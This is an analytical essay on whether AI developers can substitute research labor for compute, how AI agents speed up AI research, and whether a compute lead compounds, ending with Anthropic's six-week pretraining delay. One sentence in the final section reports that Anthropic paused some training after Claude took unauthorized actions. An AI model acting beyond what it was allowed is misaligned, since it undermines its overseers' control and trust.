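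The versions disagree because compute became cheaper relative to pay while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Developers bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which looks like substitution. But the compute needed for a frontier model grew faster than its price fell. If the price halves while a frontier model needs ten times as much compute, an experiment of the same relative size costs five times as much. Developers kept shifting their spending toward compute even as experiments became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't replace experiments with people.

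Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. If they can trust tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale, they can run 1,000 of them with the compute of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change over time. If it improves, researchers can get more useful results from the same chips, and a shortage of compute limits them less, even if the elasticity is zero.

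The data are too weak to settle how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every developer in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong fraction would not affect their result if the true fraction were constant, but it may well have changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it, although the two sources may define research differently.

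This assumption weakens the second version more, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The near-zero estimate therefore depends on how headcounts changed, since there was no record of how many experiments developers ran.

The pay figures are also uncertain, because company accounts cover only DeepMind through 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40% of total pay. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff.

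Using only data from 2020 onward lowers the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 1.49. Pricing compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which makes compute and labor weak complements. The second version's estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every test. The case for strong substitution is therefore weaker than the baseline estimate suggests. The data also end in 2024, before agents did much research.

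### Later estimates and guesses

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and offered no new estimate. They suggested that developers give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute or, more cheaply, vary the amount of AI labor. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The further the separate gains fall short of the joint gain, the more compute and labor depend on each other.

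*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. These figures come from an existing economic model of automation, so they aren't new evidence about AI developers. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could accelerate without more compute or people. But the simulations leave out experimental compute, which Whitfill and Wu found might hold research back.

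People who work on AI also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, compares three estimates. Anthropic's was roughly 40-fold, about ten times the speed-up it had observed. The post's own guess is about fivefold, and it suggests that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. If progress is proportional to research effort, the CES formula can convert these figures into elasticities.

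| Speed-up needed to double progress | Elasticity if labor's weight is one half | Elasticity if labor's weight is one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (post's author) | 0.74 | Perfect substitutes |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 0.51 | 0.83 |

A fivefold speed-up could therefore mean that labor and compute are complements or perfect substitutes, depending on labor's weight. Developers know how much they spend on each research input, so they could narrow this down without running an experiment.

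### Agents doing research work

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

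These shares show who does the work, not how much more of it gets done. Also, one Claude model was grading the work of others. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. But an agent's day isn't equivalent to a researcher's day, because over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

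The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, which could be due to agents or to the company's growing supply of compute. OpenAI says compute also limits its progress, and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether a model could get more out of experimental compute than human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. A model or an expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them on a single H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

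Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the production function, this is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experimental compute. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A developer's whole research program probably wouldn't gain this much. The tasks needed only one GPU and gave quick, clear scores, while researchers at frontier developers often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the fall wasn't statistically significant and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores. The tasks also didn't involve choosing which problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in the 540 model submissions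 they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

Models can save compute by predicting the results of experiments that researchers would otherwise run. On 1,173 past experiments, models performed halfway between a simple guess and the best possible prediction.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It then used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. This is the closest thing to a direct test of replacing experiments with AI labor.

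On one GPU, the extra thinking cost more than the compute it saved. Judging from the cost figures, it added roughly $140 to each run and saved about 11 GPU-hours, worth about $28. But if the thinking cost the same for experiments on 1,000 GPUs, the compute saved would be worth about $28,000. Developers therefore have most to gain from thinking before they run their largest experiments.

### Moving the shortage from people to chips

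Agents also need chips. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $2.35 an hour, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March, those amounts would rent about 11 and 124 H100s around the clock. The actual number of chips used is lower because customer prices include a profit margin. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

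Suppose AI agents double a developer's research labor but take 10% of its research compute away from experiments. If labor and compute have equal weights, research effort rises by 41% when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58 and by 24% when it is 0.5, but falls by 10% when it is zero. The agents therefore increase research effort unless labor and compute are almost perfect complements.

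More labor also makes each additional chip more valuable. If agents double research labor and compute stays the same, an extra unit of compute adds 16% more research effort than it did before if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and 78% more if it is 0.5. A developer with more agents therefore has reason to pay more for chips even if labor and compute are good substitutes, so agents that ease the shortage of researchers also worsen the shortage of chips.

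AI agents ease competition for some kinds of researchers more than others. High-level planning is still a very small share of what OpenAI's agents produce, while code, technical help and monitoring of experiments make up much more. Agents can do much of an ordinary engineer's work, but there is less evidence that they can replace the few hundred people who have led frontier training runs.

### Better algorithms in place of chips

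Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability level. The table lists estimates cited by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues. An improvement of 2 means the same result needs half as much compute a year later.

| Task | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Training a model to the level of GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
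| Running an open-weight model that gets a fixed score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that work at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1 |

If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a third of a competitor's compute and access to the same algorithms can match the competitor's current model about a year later. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

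The last row of the table makes this less certain for small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. A small developer would therefore get much less from many of these innovations.

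Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula in which capability is C = min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A developer with 10 units of compute gains nothing from raising A above 10, while one with 100 units keeps gaining until A reaches 100. Better algorithms and compute are complements under this formula. But developers may have found so many improvements that help at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. A developer that knew its chip supply was fixed would have looked for other improvements, and might have found more than the historical record suggests.

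Research labor can still replace compute indirectly, by producing better algorithms. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total amount of research done doubles, with a range from 1.4 to 5.7.

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily reduce demand for chips. If efficiency improves by a factor g, each unit of AI output costs 1/g as much. With a demand elasticity of size d, customers then buy g^d times as much output, and demand for chips changes by a factor of

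g^d / g = g^(d−1)

If efficiency triples and d is 0.5, developers need 42% fewer chips. If d is 1.5, they need 73% more. H100 rental prices rose sharply in the winter of 2025–26, even though algorithms were probably still improving quickly. Better models and new uses also increased demand, so the price rise doesn't prove that d is above 1. But efficiency gains weren't enough to prevent a shortage.

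The same thing can happen inside a developer. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for every training run, researchers can run twice as many experiments, unless the developer uses the saved compute to train a more capable frontier model. Developers also quickly put freed compute to other uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the number of GPUs training models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

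### What chip-constrained developers show

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that made up for scarce chips with better engineering. Export controls had limited it to chips such as the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta had reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier, and V3 matched or beat that model on most of DeepSeek's tests. V3 used only a small part of its network for each token and did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek also wrote code to reduce the time chips sat idle while data moved between them.

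Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3, while efficiency improving threefold a year would explain a factor of only 1.6 over five months. Meta's choice of a simpler design may explain part of the rest. DeepSeek's figure also covers only V3's final training, not the experiments before it. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual decline in training costs, and that companies spend such savings on better models. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, but later spending has supported his second point.

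DeepSeek still wanted more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Other Chinese developers haven't replaced compute with people either. MiniMax and Z.ai had small budgets and limited access to the best American chips, but, like Anthropic, they spent most of their money on compute.

DeepSeek published many of its methods, so developers with more chips could use them too. Smaller developers also owe some of their efficiency to compute that others have already paid for, since they can train on a larger model's outputs or copy a design that a competitor has tested at scale. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world can't easily save compute in these ways.

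## Whether a lead in inputs can grow by itself

A developer with fewer chips can stay close to its competitors through better engineering, but it may still fall behind if their extra chips help them buy even more. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, power, data and researchers, and these inputs produce better models. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If the loop is strong enough, a small lead will compound, widening without any further outside cause.

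### A simple model of the loop

The strength of the loop depends on three elasticities. Let a be the percentage by which model quality improves when inputs grow by 1%, b the percentage by which revenue rises when quality improves by 1%, and c the percentage by which inputs grow when revenue rises by 1%. One trip around the loop combines all three:

m = a·b·c

If two developers have the same elasticities and the leader starts with R times the follower's inputs, the leader will have R^m times as much as the follower after one round. If a is 0.4 and c is 1, then m is 0.8 when b is 2, and 1.2 when b is 3. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

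| Round | Leader's inputs relative to follower's, m = 0.8 | Leader's inputs relative to follower's, m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 2.02 |

The lead shrinks when m is below 1, even if both developers are growing quickly, and widens faster each round when m is above 1. The model assumes that developers learn only from their own work and spend only their own revenue. In reality, ideas spread, and investors may pay for a follower's chips.

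Cunningham and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to AI progress as a whole, and note that it can also describe a single company's revenue. Their rough estimate covers only the loop in which AI helps improve AI, holding compute and the number of researchers constant. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been rising.

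The research loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain acceleration. Their formula adds the strengths of different loops together, so a revenue loop that supplied the other 40% would be enough. But they assume that a growing company doesn't raise the price of its own inputs, and that assumption is no longer safe for buyers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How supply changes the result

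Suppose 100 units of compute sell for $1 billion each. The leader then raises its spending from $30 billion to $55 billion, while everyone else's spending stays the same.

| | Before | After, if supply is fixed | After, if supply expands at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's units | 30 | 44 | 55 |
| Follower's units | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Everyone else's units | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Price per unit | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |

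The leader ends up with 2.75 times the follower's compute whether supply is fixed or expands, because both developers pay the same price. But with fixed supply, the follower has less compute than it started with, so it has to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. If supply expands, the follower keeps all the compute it had, and it could add more if it had more to spend.

Fixed supply also weakens the leader's feedback loop, because its extra $25 billion buys 14 units of compute instead of 25. If every buyer raised its spending by half, the price would rise by half and nobody would get more compute.

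### Epoch AI's projection

In May 2026 Epoch AI asked how long the largest developers could keep growing faster than the world's supply of compute. In its illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their compute every year, while the total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two developers' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% just before the end of the fifth year. In newer data, Epoch AI reported in October that newly added capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world total grew at that rate and the two developers still quadrupled their capacity each year, their share would double in a year and a half and pass 80% in about three years.

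Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Two other developers may therefore never reach 80%, because Google and Meta would first have to rent out chips they now use themselves or fall far behind in buying new ones.

Once the two developers use nearly all available compute, their compute can't grow faster than total production. Epoch AI estimates that for their compute to keep quadrupling, spending on AI data centers and chips would have to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Progress would continue at the limit, because even constant spending adds chips each year and researchers can still improve algorithms.

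The two developers would also compete much more directly with each other. If supply is fixed and all users respond equally to price, two developers with 10% of the world's compute each have a displacement ratio of 0.11. If each has 40%, the ratio is 0.67, because other users hold only 20% of the compute and so give up less of it.

### OpenAI's case to investors

In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told investors that its compute gave it a structural advantage over Anthropic. The memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. According to Quartz, OpenAI expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and predicted that Anthropic would have seven or eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI forecast that its own capacity in 2027 would be in the low double digits. If that means 12 gigawatts, its lead would grow from about 1.4 times Anthropic's capacity to between 1.5 and 1.7 times.

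OpenAI described its lead as "materially ahead and widening" and attributed this to a version of the feedback loop. New infrastructure would let it train better models and serve them more cheaply, and the savings would pay for products that brought in more customers. It also said Anthropic's caution in buying compute looked like a failure to foresee demand. Anthropic replied by pointing to its agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027.

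OpenAI was right that Anthropic had bought too little compute, and within a month Anthropic was renting Colossus 1. But OpenAI's larger supply did not keep it ahead in revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

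The gap in compute spending has narrowed too. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 its compute spending was close to 80% of OpenAI's planned quarterly average. OpenAI's initial lead looked smaller in the memo's power figures, but no measure suggests that it widened in 2026.

### What the record can show

Anthropic's rise shows that a developer with a little over 70% of a competitor's power capacity can overtake it in revenue. This doesn't show that the loop is weak, because Anthropic used its new revenue to buy compute, as one would expect from the loop. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Growth that speeds up as companies get larger is consistent with a strong loop, although Todd points out that part of the acceleration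 came from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up more of the total.

The loop may therefore be strong for the industry without protecting the leading developer. Anthropic made a large share of its sales to businesses, particularly for programming, and those customers paid well. In the model, this gives Anthropic a higher b than OpenAI. A developer with a higher b can overtake one with more inputs, even if each would pull away from an identical developer that started with fewer.

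The comparison also covers only a modest lead. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute by Epoch AI's chip estimates, and the gap in research compute was probably smaller. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if one developer had ten times as much compute as another.

Having plenty of chips wasn't enough to start the loop for SpaceXAI, which didn't turn them into a model business that could pay for its sites. It had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and in 2026 SpaceX began renting much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

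The rental fits two explanations. SpaceXAI may have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to inputs, such as weaker products or trouble connecting its sites. Or the loop may be so strong that a developer with little revenue gains more by renting its chips to a stronger competitor than by using them. SpaceX also earns enough from the rentals to build more data centers, so it could resume competing with more chips than it rented out.

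These companies' histories can rule out the claim that the developer with the most compute always stays ahead, but they aren't enough to estimate m. For that, researchers would need to know what each developer would have earned with different amounts of compute. Two years of data from a few companies can't show this, especially when their products, managers and investors also differed.

### How far behind the followers are

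Followers have stayed months behind, not years.

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers with one another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Chinese models with the US frontier | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Best open-weight models with best closed models, general capabilities | About 4 months | Epoch AI, mid-2026 |
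| Best open-weight model with closed models, cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The estimates for US and Chinese developers come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and are a chief executive's judgment, not a measurement. The four-month gap is an average since January, from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The cyber figure covers a narrower set of skills, so it doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind during the year.

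Followers trail much further in revenue than in model quality. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. A developer with slightly worse models may therefore lose a lot of sales, which would make b large. But Chinese developers also charge less, give many models away and have trouble selling to some foreign customers. Their models aren't yet years behind despite their low revenue, which suggests that they have other sources of money or can copy much of what the leaders discover.

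A lead that stays constant in months can still grow in capability. If progress doubles in speed, four months will bring as much progress as eight months did before. In mid-2026 the four-month gap equaled about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If each point makes research 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, eight points would make it about twice as productive.

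Followers can usually get part of that advantage by paying to use a competitor's released models in their own research. The leader's exclusive advantage comes from models it hasn't released and from using its own models without paying the customer price.

### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Buying compute early can widen a lead when prices are rising. The price of renting an H100 for a year rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so a developer that signed in October could rent 38% more H100s for the same money than one that waited until March. When prices aren't rising so quickly, a follower that buys later can get more compute for each dollar, because Epoch AI finds that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The early buyer also gains nothing from its place in the queue until the supplier delivers, which may be later than promised.

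The leader can usually borrow at lower rates too, because lenders trust a company with more revenue. But suppliers with good credit can help a follower borrow, as Broadcom and Google did for Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced that expansion when it still earned less than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and its partners in the financing, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, describe it as the first deal in a program to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, by 2028.

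Suppliers have reasons to support more than one developer. A chip maker with only one large customer would have to accept lower prices and could lose most of its sales if that customer failed. But suppliers may not support every developer that has fallen behind. A developer without a promising product or a supplier willing to guarantee its debts will find it much harder to catch up.

Developers can copy one another through hiring, published methods and model outputs, which narrows gaps in models much faster than gaps in chips. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But copying doesn't give the follower another data center, so it may match the leader's last model and still lack the computing power to build the next one.

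Ideas can spread within weeks, so a developer with better algorithms may have only a few months before others catch up. New data centers and chip factories take far longer to build, so a developer that has reserved more compute may keep its advantage until its contracts end.

### Could AI-assisted research make a lead durable?

In January 2025 Amodei argued that AI's ability to help build better AI might let a country turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He was writing about the United States and China, but the same reasoning could apply to companies. A year later, in an essay quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. If that happened, the developer with the best model would also have the best AI researcher, and could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed.

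Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

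The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the work METR measured also has clear right answers, which makes it easier for AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence partly to avoid helping other developers, so it evidently thinks competitors could copy some of its methods.

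The opposing argument is that AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but most research compute goes to experiments, not final training runs. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute for experiments once AI made them more productive. Allowing for growth in experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

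Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula in which

progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labor and compute doubles its speed. To double the speed without more compute, a developer would need 3.5 times as much labor. Better AI researchers therefore help a great deal, but adding more of them helps less and less unless compute grows too.

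A compute bottleneck would make a lead in AI researchers less decisive, but it wouldn't necessarily make leads shorter, because it would favor whoever had the most chips. By the same formula, a developer with half the leader's effective research labor could keep up if it had 2.3 times as much research compute. Google might manage that by giving Google DeepMind more of its chips, but a start-up couldn't.

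AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two steps each account for half the compute in a training run. If AI agents cut the compute for the first step to almost nothing, the developer would need about half as much compute overall, but further improvements to that step would save very little. The developer's lead would widen for a while and then stop growing unless the agents also learned to improve the other step, though it could still last for years.

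### What a slowdown releases

A developer that slows down may free some of its inputs, but its competitors benefit only if they can get those inputs. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects.

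Those employees still work for Anthropic. Earlier in the year, when the company paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, it similarly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic can also keep most of the compute. Its take-or-pay contracts give it a strong reason to use the chips for customers, experiments or safety research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might use the time and compute for later training stages of models it had already pretrained. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown that would answer this.

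OpenAI likewise reused most of the chips it freed when it restricted work on its Astra model in August. Slowing down can also increase the need for compute. Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring during this period required extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

By a rough calculation, a short delay would release little compute even if Anthropic gave up the chips. Research and training take at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill. If a tenth of that goes to final training runs, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, those runs use an average of 7% to 10% of Anthropic's compute over a year, though the share could be several times higher while a run is under way. Pretraining is only part of those runs. At Anthropic's share of the world total in December 2025, all the compute for final training runs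 would average 0.5% to 1% of the world's AI compute. If Anthropic returned all of it to the market and every buyer responded equally to price, OpenAI would get between an eighth and a sixth of it.

A longer slowdown could release much more.

| Input | During a six-week delay | During a slowdown of several years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute on long contracts | The developer keeps it for other work | Contracts end and others can rent the chips |
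| Short-term compute | The developer may rent less of it | Others can rent all of it |
| Future chips | Orders barely change | Smaller orders leave wafers and memory for others |
| Electricity | Idle chips leave power for other users of the same grid | Other companies can take over unused sites |
| Researchers | They move to other projects | Some may join competitors |
| Training data | Nothing to release | Nothing to release |

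If the present delay helps competitors, it would most likely be through short-term compute, which made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter. If Anthropic serves customers with chips it had set aside for pretraining, it can rent fewer expensive machines elsewhere, and another developer can rent the ones it no longer needs. This would release some compute to the market even though Anthropic kept all its contracted capacity.

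The delay may matter more for time than for inputs, but estimates of its effect differ widely. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

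These claims can both be true because they are about different things. Anthropic's next pretrained model may arrive six weeks later than planned. But if its researchers spend that time finding better algorithms, the model may be stronger when it arrives, and later models may hardly be delayed. So a competitor could lead for several weeks without gaining a lasting advantage.

Keeping new models out of research would slow a developer more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the government to require, would delay full automation by about two months.

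In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait affects successive generations of AI models, but the delay is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

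Competitors gain most from a slowdown when only one developer slows. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that does can limit its losses by keeping its chips and staff, as Anthropic appears to be doing. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also paused model launches, which could reduce its sales. If it lost enough customers, the loop would begin to run in reverse, leaving Anthropic with less money for chips and the competitors that won those customers with more.
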